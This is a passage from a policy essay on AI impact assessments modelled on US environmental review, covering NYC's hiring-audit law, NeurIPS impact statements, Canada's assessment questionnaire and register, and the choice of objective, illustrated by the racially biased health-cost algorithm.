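| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of work. The researchers also added employers whose audits they already knew about, which probably raised the count. On the other hand, the students could not see notices that employers sent only after someone applied.

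These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a breach from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

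The published audits were also surprisingly favourable, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has a reason to hide a poor result, since a rejected candidate could use it in a discrimination case. If employers did hide poor results, the public record left out the tools that most needed attention. The results in *Null Compliance* are consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it.

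Some employers stopped using the tools to avoid the law. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers doing the same, even though the city had not yet enforced the law. It is hard to know whether this helped applicants, because no law requires employers to disclose the bias of human recruiters.

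A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, covering July 2023 to June 2025, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

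Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the city missed faults in published audits, but it does not cover employers who had decided that the law did not apply to them, and they are the harder test of a trigger that employers apply themselves.

The commissioner testified to the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the law and few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The low number of complaints is weak evidence that violations were rare, because calls were misrouted and candidates may not know that software scored them.

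The department accepted 10 of the state audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Its policy may have changed since then. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that a new commissioner had promised to emphasise enforcing existing laws.

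### A trigger for the choice of objective

If a video company changed its recommender system to reward watch time instead of viewers' ratings, none of the AI laws described here would reliably require an assessment. The EU's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary video feeds, the federal memorandum covers only government agencies, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only above their size thresholds.

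Some rules address changes to a system in use, but they don't focus on changes to its objective. Colorado's 2024 law required a new assessment within 90 days of a substantial modification, but only if the change created a new risk of discrimination. Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes draft Illinois rules that would require employers to notify workers within 30 days of adopting a "substantially updated" system. The rules would not require employers to assess it. Under Article 27, an organisation must update its assessment if it considers that the required information has changed. That information covers how the organisation uses the system, on whom, with what risks and with what safeguards, but not the system's objective, which a supplier could change without the organisation knowing.

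The most direct solution would be to require whoever sets the objective to begin an assessment whenever they choose or change the label, the reward, the raters' instructions or the weights. The duty could be limited to systems that reach many people or make important decisions about them. It would have applied to CarCorp's team when it chose a credit score of 500, provided the law counted access to car loans as important. The company would complete a short study of the objective before training or tuning, then test the resulting system before release.

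This trigger would also suit systems that change constantly. Cursor would need a new assessment only when it changed how it turned users' reactions into rewards, not for every new version of its coding model.

Developers adjust rewards often, so the law would need exclusions for minor changes, like NEPA's for hiking trails. Deciding what counts as minor would be difficult. OpenAI's reward for the "Nerdy" personality might well have passed as minor before the references to goblins spread. Companies could log every excluded change and the reason for excluding it, so that an assessor could trace later problems to a particular change. The law could also count small changes together, so that a company couldn't avoid assessment by splitting up a large one.

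Harm can grow even when nobody changes the objective, as the loss of sleep did in the watch-time example. A second trigger could therefore require a new assessment whenever a tracked value fell a set amount below its starting level. This would work only for values that someone had already thought to track.

New York's experience also suggests a remedy for rules that let companies decide for themselves whether they need an assessment. The law could require a company that considers itself exempt to file a short signed statement of its reasons in a public register. The regulator could then check a sample of these statements and question companies that had filed neither a statement nor an assessment. With this register, the Cornell students could have told which employers claimed an exemption and which had filed nothing.

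## Which harms the assessment must look for

Once a law triggers an assessment, someone has to decide which harms it will cover. Under NEPA, the agency does this during scoping. If the agency leaves out an effect at this stage, nobody predicts its size, compares it across the alternatives or looks for ways to reduce it.

### Direct, indirect and cumulative effects

The 1978 rules divided effects into three kinds. A direct effect happens at the same time and place as the project, such as when the bypass buries part of the marsh. An indirect effect comes later or further away but is reasonably foreseeable, such as the petrol stations and houses that developers build along the new road. A cumulative effect is the combined result of the project and other past, present and likely future projects, whoever carries them out.

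Cumulative effects are easy to miss because each project can look harmless by itself. Suppose herons stop nesting in the marsh once it shrinks below 50 hectares. The marsh now covers 65 hectares, the bypass would take 10, and a warehouse planned by another company would take another 10. Either project alone would leave 55 hectares, but together they would leave 45. If both were built, the herons would stop nesting there, even though an honest study of each project could have predicted that they would stay.

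AI systems can do harm in all three ways. Hiring software does direct harm when it rejects a good applicant. Schools might then start coaching pupils to score well on the software, which would be an indirect effect. Harm can also add up across companies. If every large employer in a city bought the same product, the same applicant could be rejected at all of them, and no single employer's assessment would show it. If each of five apps shortens a teenager's sleep by 12 minutes a night, each company can report a minor effect even though the teenager loses an hour.

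Every effect is a difference from what would have happened without the project. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, point out that this makes assessment partly a thought experiment, because nobody can observe that alternative. The choice of baseline also matters, because if the highway agency treated today's 65 hectares as the marsh's natural size, it would overlook the marshland that farmers had already drained.

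### What early statements left out

NEPA protects the "human environment", so its impact statements could have covered effects on communities as well as on marshes. In *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process*, the political scientists Friesema and Culhane (1976) checked whether they did. Over three years, they had read several hundred statements and taken part in about 100 reviews, which involved 20 lead agencies and projects in 30 states.

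Friesema and Culhane found that officials typically covered only one social effect in an impact statement, the project's economic benefit, and used it to justify the project. When officials mentioned other social effects, they usually just listed them, without predicting their direction or size. They might calculate that an energy project would double or triple a county's population, for example, but not discuss what this would do to crime, public services or people's homes. Agencies routinely promised new wildlife habitat to replace what a reservoir would flood. Yet Friesema and Culhane knew of no statement that proposed a way to reduce a social harm, and only one that hinted at it.

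Some harms appeared under headings where few readers would look for them. A proposed ski area in New Mexico would have made it easier for outsiders to reach land sacred to the Taos Pueblo. The Forest Service discussed this under "wilderness" rather than as a religious or cultural matter. The Army Corps of Engineers counted the loss of a pine grove that its dam would flood as a benefit to air quality, on the grounds that conifers give off "noxious emissions".

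Friesema and Culhane offered several explanations. Government guidelines and court decisions emphasised air, water and land, and most of the people writing statements had trained in the natural sciences. One official joked that researchers studying the social effects of coal mining needed only to find out "whether a cowboy can shovel coal". Agencies had also committed money and prestige to their projects by the time they wrote the statements.

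Some subjects were also taboo. An agency that claims to serve the whole public cannot easily write that its project will help one group at another's expense. Friesema and Culhane thought an impact statement on a new road in northern New Mexico would almost certainly not discuss in any detail whether newcomers would outnumber the Hispanic residents. A video company could find it similarly awkward to write that much of the extra watch time came from teenagers who wanted to stop and couldn't.

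This evidence comes from NEPA's first five years and from two people who took sides in many of the reviews and gave their overall judgement rather than a count. But the Trans-Alaska Pipeline fits the pattern. Data & Society's *Measuring Justice*, drawing on a 1991 article by the environmental scholar Rabel Burdge, reports that Inuit leaders feared the pipeline and its influx of construction workers would change their whole way of life. The impact statement covered ecological effects on people and wildlife but did not fully examine these social effects, and the pipeline's supporters used the statement to justify construction.

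### The Utah railway and its oil

Indirect effects raise a different problem, because another organisation often causes the final harm. The Supreme Court dealt with this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah.

Seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway line from the oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national rail network. They needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency. According to the law firm Fredrikson, the Board prepared a 3,600-page impact statement on building and running the line. The railway was likely to lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining of crude oil on the Gulf Coast. The Board mentioned both in its statement but did not fully analyse their environmental effects. It then approved the line because of its transport and economic benefits.

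Environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the approval. A federal appeals court agreed that the Board's analysis was too narrow, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* explains. On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch not participating. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* reports that the Court held that NEPA did not require the Board to consider upstream and downstream projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. The Court also held that the appeals court should have deferred more to the Board.

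The justices agreed on the result but split 5–3 on the reasoning, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) reports. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, treated the oil wells and refineries as separate projects. Under that approach, an agency may still have to study its own project's distant or delayed effects, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. Justice Sotomayor, writing for herself and two others, reasoned that the Board could not have rejected the railway over what other people did with the oil.

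Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of NEPA's Analysis* (2025) quotes the majority's complaint that project opponents had turned NEPA into a "blunt and haphazard tool" for stopping or slowing construction. But Foley Hoag's *Supreme Court Holds That Agencies Have "Substantial" Discretion* warns that the ruling could weaken reviews as well as shorten them.

The ruling allows a lopsided comparison, in which an agency can count the economic benefit of carrying oil in favour of approval but leave out the damage from producing and refining the same oil. Much of the railway's economic benefit would presumably come from carrying oil. One argument for the ruling is that the Board regulates railways, and other authorities can review wells and refineries. But those authorities will consider each well or refinery after the railway exists, and none of them can decide whether to build the railway.

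The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, has since applied the ruling to cumulative effects. *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* (Anchondo and Farah, 2026) reports that the commission announced the change on 18 June 2026 in an order approving a gas project in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Its chair, Laura Swett, argued that NEPA does not require a cumulative analysis and said FERC would no longer "waste valuable staff and applicant time and money" on one. Under this approach, the highway agency could study the bypass without mentioning the warehouse, and nobody would predict the loss of the herons.

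A similar rule for AI would let the developer of a general-purpose model ignore what its customers build, such as a hospital's triage tool or a lender's chatbot, because each would count as a separate project. But AI developers usually have more control than the Board had, since they can retrain the model, restrict its uses by contract or refuse a customer. Justice Sotomayor's reason for leaving out the oil would excuse them less often. It would not excuse a company that chose its own recommender system's objective, because that company could change the objective.

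### What AI researchers wrote when asked for harms

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI research conferences, required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. The guidance was brief and named no particular harms, so these sections show which harms AI researchers think of by themselves.

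Reviewers could not reject a paper solely for its impact statement, but they could flag ethical concerns. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report that 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

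In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) drew statements at random from the 1,899 papers and sorted their contents into themes. A statement could fit several themes. The researchers stopped after 300 statements, when further ones added little new.

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
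| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Working across more tasks or settings | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

AI researchers already measure and try to improve many of these qualities. They often presented efficiency as a benefit without explaining whom it would help. About two-thirds of the statements mentioned someone or some field that the work might affect, but only a tenth discussed when the effects might appear. Some researchers named no negative effects, and one team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others ended a list of benefits with a brief warning, for example that an army might use the method.

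Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined all 1,898 papers from the conference. The median statement had 138 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. On average, statements used words like "positive" 4.6 times and words like "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since a researcher may mention a use in healthcare as a benefit without using any such word. Still, Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements and found the same lean towards benefits.

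A few statements were much more thorough. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some team members' main contribution was this analysis. Another team warned that its method for predicting disease risk from genes could widen health gaps, because most genetic studies cover people of European ancestry and the predictions work best for them.

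Most teams put in less effort than that. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which the vast majority spent less than two hours on their statement and only 16% sought outside help. The range of experience was also narrow. Two-thirds of the papers had a researcher based in North America, and only three had one based in Africa.

An earlier British experiment had a similar result. According to Prunkl and colleagues, nanoscience researchers applying for a grant had to list any environmental, health or social risks and ethical concerns. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, very few discussed the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. Some told interviewers they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

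NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist in 2021, which includes a question about whether the researchers discussed any potential negative effects on society. The conference's guidance indicates that papers should include this discussion, but researchers can put it anywhere in the paper. They are no longer prompted to list benefits. But the discussion now counts towards the page limit, and readers who want to compare papers have to search for it.

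### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has officials fill in an online form of mostly fixed-choice questions instead of asking them an open question about harms. A 2019 government directive requires federal agencies to complete this form, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for automated systems that make or support decisions. Metcalf and colleagues quote several of the questions, including whether the stakes of the decisions are very high, whether their effects are reversible and whether the agency has made someone accountable for the system.

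The form converts the answers into points and displays the running scores at the bottom of the page. The scores place the system in one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the agency must adopt. The form has clear advantages over the NeurIPS statements because every agency answers the same questions, none can opt out with a two-word answer, and a high score has consequences.

But the score is itself a proxy. Two systems with the same answers get the same score, even if one also causes a harm that no question covers. An agency that wants fewer safeguards can try to lower the score instead of the harm. Metcalf and colleagues also cite Canadian critics who consider scored yes-or-no questions a shallow form of accountability, because the agency does not have to explain how the system works or which measures its designers used.

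In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested how such forms affect the people who fill them in. They divided 38 students on an AI ethics course into teams, and each student played a scientist, a product manager or a user representative. Each team assessed an imaginary video chatbot, which either conducted job interviews or served any purpose the user chose. The teams used Canada's form, Microsoft's or one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Before and after the exercise, the students listed the three issues they thought most important.

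The forms influenced which harms the students considered. Only five students added stereotyping to their lists, and all five had used Microsoft's form, which has an explicit question about it. Several who had used the American form, the only one with a question about people under 18, became concerned about children. Half of all the students also changed their minds about which broad value, such as safety or fairness, was most urgent.

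One student who had used Canada's form also complained that no question covered accessibility or asked which groups might suffer most. Canada has since added questions about accessibility. Other students found that the form didn't suit the general-purpose chatbot because the form asks what the system is for. Several did not understand how the form calculated its scores. One wanted to see which answers "would result in a lower score". That information could help a team improve its design, but a dishonest team could use it to choose its answers.

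The study was small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. No group discussed the chatbot without a form, so some of the new concerns may have come from talking to teammates. But discussion alone would not easily explain why only users of the form that mentioned stereotyping raised it as a concern.

### What Canada's AI Register leaves out

In November 2025 the Canadian government also published an AI Register, which lists systems that federal bodies are developing or already using. The register is separate from the questionnaire, which assesses a system in advance. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries, from 42 organisations, and coded the information in each about the technology, the office around it and the judgement of the people using it.

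About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and the entries mostly described technical abilities and time savings. They rarely explained how staff learned to use a system or recognise its mistakes. Some entries described a system as a pilot or an experiment, which at least signals uncertainty. Others emphasised accuracy and reliability without discussing errors, and many did not mention uncertainty. Nearly a quarter did not specify what data the system used.

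SSAName3, a border agency tool, flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry gives almost no information about how officers review its flags, so a reader cannot tell whether officers may ignore a flag or must search the person flagged.

Many of these gaps may come from the register's design. Das and colleagues list fields for a system's description, users, status, abilities, data, results and supplier, but none for possible harms. An agency could fill in all of these fields and still leave the harms out. The study also examined only what officials wrote, so it could have missed good staff training that they didn't mention.

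Some systems may be missing. Das and colleagues could not find an entry for Chinook, a much-criticised tool that immigration officials have used to process visa applications. It might be listed under another name, but an applicant affected by it would not know where to look.

The questionnaire could fill some of these gaps if the public could read the results. But Das and colleagues cite research that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. This figure does not show how many agencies broke the rules, because not every tool needs an assessment. A translation program, for example, may make no decisions about people.

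### When the measure drifts from the harm

Even when a form names the right harm, assessors still need a way to record it. Metcalf and colleagues distinguish between harms, which people suffer in their own circumstances, and impacts, which are the standard measures that institutions agree to act on. An environmental assessor may record the level of a pollutant in a river, while the people downstream experience illness, spoiled crops and the loss of a place to swim. The pollutant level is an impact, and it can be a poor proxy for these harms. Regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural problems in children.

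Metcalf and colleagues' most serious example is Facebook in Myanmar. Critics accused the company of a key role in the conflict there, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 Facebook had a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, assess its effects on human rights in the country. The consultants listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression, including that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. The assessment was of some use, since Facebook removed accounts linked to the military after it and after public pressure. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants never mentioned the refugee crisis. They used the word "genocide" twice, both times in connection with Facebook's helpful actions.

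The second example is a system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps officials decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Its designers could not measure abuse directly, so the system predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. Metcalf and colleagues draw on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argues that these predictions can miss abuse that never reaches officials and can repeat any bias in how officials treat poor and minority families. Testing the system against records of those reports and placements would not reveal these problems, as with arrests used as a proxy for crime.

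The watch-time example has the same weakness. Suppose the video company agrees to protect sleep and measures it by the minutes teenagers spend in the app after midnight. It could cut those minutes by logging them out then. If the teenagers lay awake worrying about what they had seen, the assessment would report an improvement in sleep even though they slept no better.

Metcalf and colleagues would keep agreed measures, which a regulator needs to set a limit or compare two designs, but they want assessors to keep checking each measure against people's experience. They describe an "assessor's regress", in which the only way to know whether an assessment has found all the harms is to assess the harms again. They think the process can stop only when the company, outside experts, affected people and a body with the power to demand changes agree that the list of harms is good enough. Their cases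 show that measures can stop matching the harms they are meant to capture, but not how often this happens or that such an agreement would prevent it.

### Widening the list

The NeurIPS statements and the classroom study suggest that open questions and lists have opposite weaknesses. Most researchers who were asked an open question returned to familiar concerns. Students given a list noticed the harms on it, but a list can draw attention away from everything else. An assessor can collect answers to the open question before showing the list. Johnson and Heidari's students worked in roughly this order. Before they saw the forms, they raised problems specific to their product, such as candidates cheating in an automated interview. Afterwards they added new concerns, including job losses and the need for records that outsiders could audit.

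Neither method helps much if everyone answering works for the company. Friesema and Culhane found that public comments under NEPA changed who was heard. In 1973 environmentalists and conservationists made up 7% of the public contacts of a sample of Forest Service rangers but sent a quarter of the comments on the agency's impact statements. Loggers and other commercial or development interests made up two-thirds of the contacts but sent 17% of the comments.

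Commenters could also raise issues that the agencies treated as taboo. When critics warned that a watershed project in Idaho would leave too little water in a trout stream, the agency in charge was not persuaded. But the project also needed a permit from the Bureau of Land Management, which read the comments. The Bureau made protecting the trout a condition of approval, and the sponsors then cancelled the project.

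Friesema and Culhane estimated that agencies had altered, at least somewhat, about half of the decisions they took part in, but had rarely improved the statements. The neglected harms therefore appeared mainly in the comments, which agencies almost always printed in the final statement. An AI law could copy this by requiring companies to publish objections in full beside their own assessment.

Comments worked best when they were detailed and technically sound, and agencies often dismissed people who only stated a preference. A teenager who sleeps badly because of a recommender system is unlikely to write a technical critique of it. Metcalf and colleagues argue that people like this are often the leading experts on the harm they suffer, and that companies should pay them for their help. Data & Society adds that organisers may choose the wrong people to speak for a community, overlook disagreements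 within it or keep asking the same few advocacy groups to work for nothing.

These studies do not measure how many harms affected people would add to an AI company's list. A regulator could find out fairly cheaply by giving the same system to the company's staff and to a paid panel of users, parents and teachers, asking each group to list harms independently, and comparing the lists.

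## Comparing the proposal with alternatives

Comparing a proposal with alternatives shows which of its harms the agency could avoid. Suppose the highway agency reports that the marsh route would destroy 10 hectares. A reader may regret the loss but assume that any bypass would cause it. If the agency adds that the northern route would destroy only 2 hectares and cost $6 million more, the reader can see that the state would be giving up 8 hectares to save $6 million, and can argue about whether the saving justifies the loss.

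The old NEPA rules called the comparison of alternatives the "heart" of the impact statement. Agencies had to "rigorously explore and objectively evaluate all reasonable alternatives", present their effects side by side and briefly explain why they had dropped others (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). When the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ, 1978) issued the rules, it listed the emphasis on alternatives among its measures for reducing paperwork, because agencies could concentrate on the real choices and write less about everything else. The World Bank's *Analysis of Alternatives in Environmental Assessment* (1996) ranks a fair comparison among the most important contributions an assessment can make to a decision.

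The comparison includes doing nothing, which has effects of its own. Without a bypass, lorries would keep driving through the town.

### How a narrow purpose removes the choice

Under Part 1502 of the rules, an agency also had to state the "underlying purpose and need" for its project. This statement largely determines which alternatives count as reasonable. If the highway agency's stated purpose is to reduce traffic in the town centre, it has to consider the northern route, a wider road and perhaps a freight railway, but only the marsh route may qualify if the purpose is to build a four-lane road south of the town for under $40 million.

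According to *Federal Environmental Impact Statements*, agencies and courts agree that an impact statement need not evaluate an option that fails to meet the declared purpose. Agencies also tend to choose whichever option meets that purpose best. An inflated purpose therefore favors the agency's own plan both in deciding which alternatives to evaluate and in choosing among those that remain.

A dispute over an airport in Toledo, Ohio, shows how an agency's goal can limit the alternatives it considers. The port authority wanted to attract Burlington, an air cargo company, by lengthening a runway and building new facilities, which required approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency accepted the goal of a cargo hub in Toledo and studied only two options in detail, expanding the airport and leaving it as it was. Airports in other cities could not meet that goal, however few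 people lived near them. A federal appeals court accepted this choice of alternatives in 1991, but warned that an agency may not define its goal so narrowly that only one option could achieve it.

The requirement has since become weaker. The July 2020 revision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) required agencies to limit themselves to "a reasonable number" of alternatives. The revised section, *Alternatives including the proposed action*, also dropped the duty to explore "all" reasonable options and the sentence calling the section the heart of the impact statement. In 2023 Congress amended NEPA itself to require agencies to study a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. When an agency considers doing nothing, it must include any environmental harm that would result. Since the agency usually writes the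 purpose, it keeps most of its old control over which alternatives are studied.

### How real the alternatives were

In *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment*, Steinemann (2001) studied American assessments and found that agencies often chose their alternatives arbitrarily, to suit narrow project goals and a plan they already favoured. They could overlook less harmful options or drop them informally before the formal analysis began, so those options would not appear in the impact statement. The public often joined too late to influence the list of alternatives. Earlier strategic decisions, such as whether a region needed a new road, might never have been assessed.

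This may be why assessments so often soften a project instead of changing it. But Ortolano and Shepherd cite an evaluation of the Dutch system that credited assessments with better locations for some projects and the withdrawal of some unsound ones.

Planning for the Carmel River in California shows how much depends on the question an agency asks. *NEPA and the Consideration of Alternatives* (Randolph and Ortolano, 1976) follows the Army Corps of Engineers' planning there because it began in December 1970, after NEPA took effect, so environmental information could have influenced the options from the start. The area's wells and reservoirs could safely supply about 22,200 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). A regional association projected annual demand of 23,500 acre-feet by 2000. A water company proposed a dam that would raise the supply to about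 34,200 acre-feet, and the Corps proposed a larger one that would raise it to about 58,200.

On those figures, the shortfall in 2000 would have been 1,300 acre-feet, which is tiny compared with either dam. A county committee was considering treated wastewater and imported water instead. But state regulators thought the existing supply was smaller than others had estimated, and the Corps intended its dam to serve several purposes in a valley that also flooded. Whether wastewater was a reasonable alternative depended on whether the purpose was to cover the shortfall, support more growth or control floods as well.

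Doing nothing was not neutral in Carmel either. In 1973, regulators restricted new water connections, which held back building. Many residents wanted to limit growth, while large landowners wanted to develop their property. An analyst who took the projected population as given would have treated one side's preference as a fact.

### Alternatives to an objective

For an AI system, the alternatives are other labels, other reward weights, other measures of success, a narrower use of the system, or no system. The table uses the earlier watch-time example to show what a comparison would add. It gives the end point of each option when the company's objective counts only watch time and revenue.

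| Option | Watch time | Revenue | Sleep | Company's objective | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise watch time and revenue | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Do the same, but keep sleep at 3 or above | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| Count sleep equally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Do not launch | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.46 | 5.70 |

The company's plan ranks first on the company's own objective and last on welfare, below not launching at all. If the company wrote that its purpose was to maximise watch time and revenue, it could exclude the alternatives in the other three rows, just as the highway agency could exclude the northern route. An AI law would therefore have to require the company to state what the system is for, such as helping people find videos they are glad to have watched, without naming the metric it has already chosen.

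Organisations do abandon systems, although companies may treat the last row as unrealistic. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines cases in which organisations stopped designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harm, either by choice or because the law required it. Stopping is usually cheaper before launch than after customers and staff have come to rely on the system.

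### The health-cost algorithm

The best-documented comparison of AI objectives came from outside researchers, and no law required it. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing support and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested a widely used tool of this type.

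The study used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to produce a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The score was supposed to reflect patients' need for care, but the tool was trained to predict their total medical costs.

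Obermeyer and colleagues first compared Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores.

The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. If a White patient just above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, repeating this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

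Testing the tool against its own label, cost, would have missed the problem. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the tool predicted costs about equally well for both. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise concludes that the tool would have passed a conventional validity check.

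To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only what each predicted, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
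| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models performed reasonably well on all three outcomes, and a manufacturer could have defended any of the labels. Yet the proportion of Black patients in the selected group nearly doubled between the first row and the last. Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions would lower the group's share of all spending by 4.4 percentage points and raise its share of all chronic illness by 4.3 points. A health system could reasonably debate that trade, but it would need to see more than the first row to do so.

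The 26.7% in the table is much lower than the 46.5% in the simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% under random selection within each band of scores. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Their review was therefore a poor substitute for a better label. The study did not test doctors choosing patients without any score, so the comparison lacks NEPA's no-action alternative.

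The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis, and had taken no money from it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, while the tool still did not use race.

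Obermeyer and colleagues could see the tool's inputs, scores and label, as well as what later happened to the patients, which most outsiders can't. A mandatory comparison of labels could have produced similar results before the tool reached any hospital, but only if the manufacturer had included a measure of health among the labels and broken the results down by race. Nobody at the manufacturer seems to have noticed what the label left out, so the company might have done neither without being told to.

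### What has changed since 2019

The researchers later worked with dozens of health organisations, insurers, technology companies and regulators. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report that the most common cause of bias they found was an algorithm aimed at the wrong target. They advise organisations to write down what an algorithm ought to predict, retrain it on labels closer to that ideal, compare the results, and suspend it if nothing works.

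Common practice has changed less. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmes for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes, still typically rank patients by predicted cost or hospital use.

Sheth and colleagues compared two objectives in live use at clinics in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. In September 2024 the other group began ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk. When the researchers ranked the same patients both ways, the top thirds had only 20.4% of patients in common. The new ranking placed people with recent diagnoses and problems such as refused prescriptions higher, while the old one placed people with several long-standing illnesses higher.

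The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the 187.5 expected. This very large effect needs confirmation, because the clinics were not randomly assigned and every author but one works for the company that ran the programme and could profit from the algorithm. Both objectives also count hospital visits rather than illness, so neither ranking would necessarily favour the sickest patients.

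Federal rules barely address the choice of label. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age and similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The tool in the 2019 study used age and sex, so the rule would have applied, but officials checking its inputs would have had no particular reason to question its label. A court has since struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity, but HHS (2026) describes the core protections as still in force.

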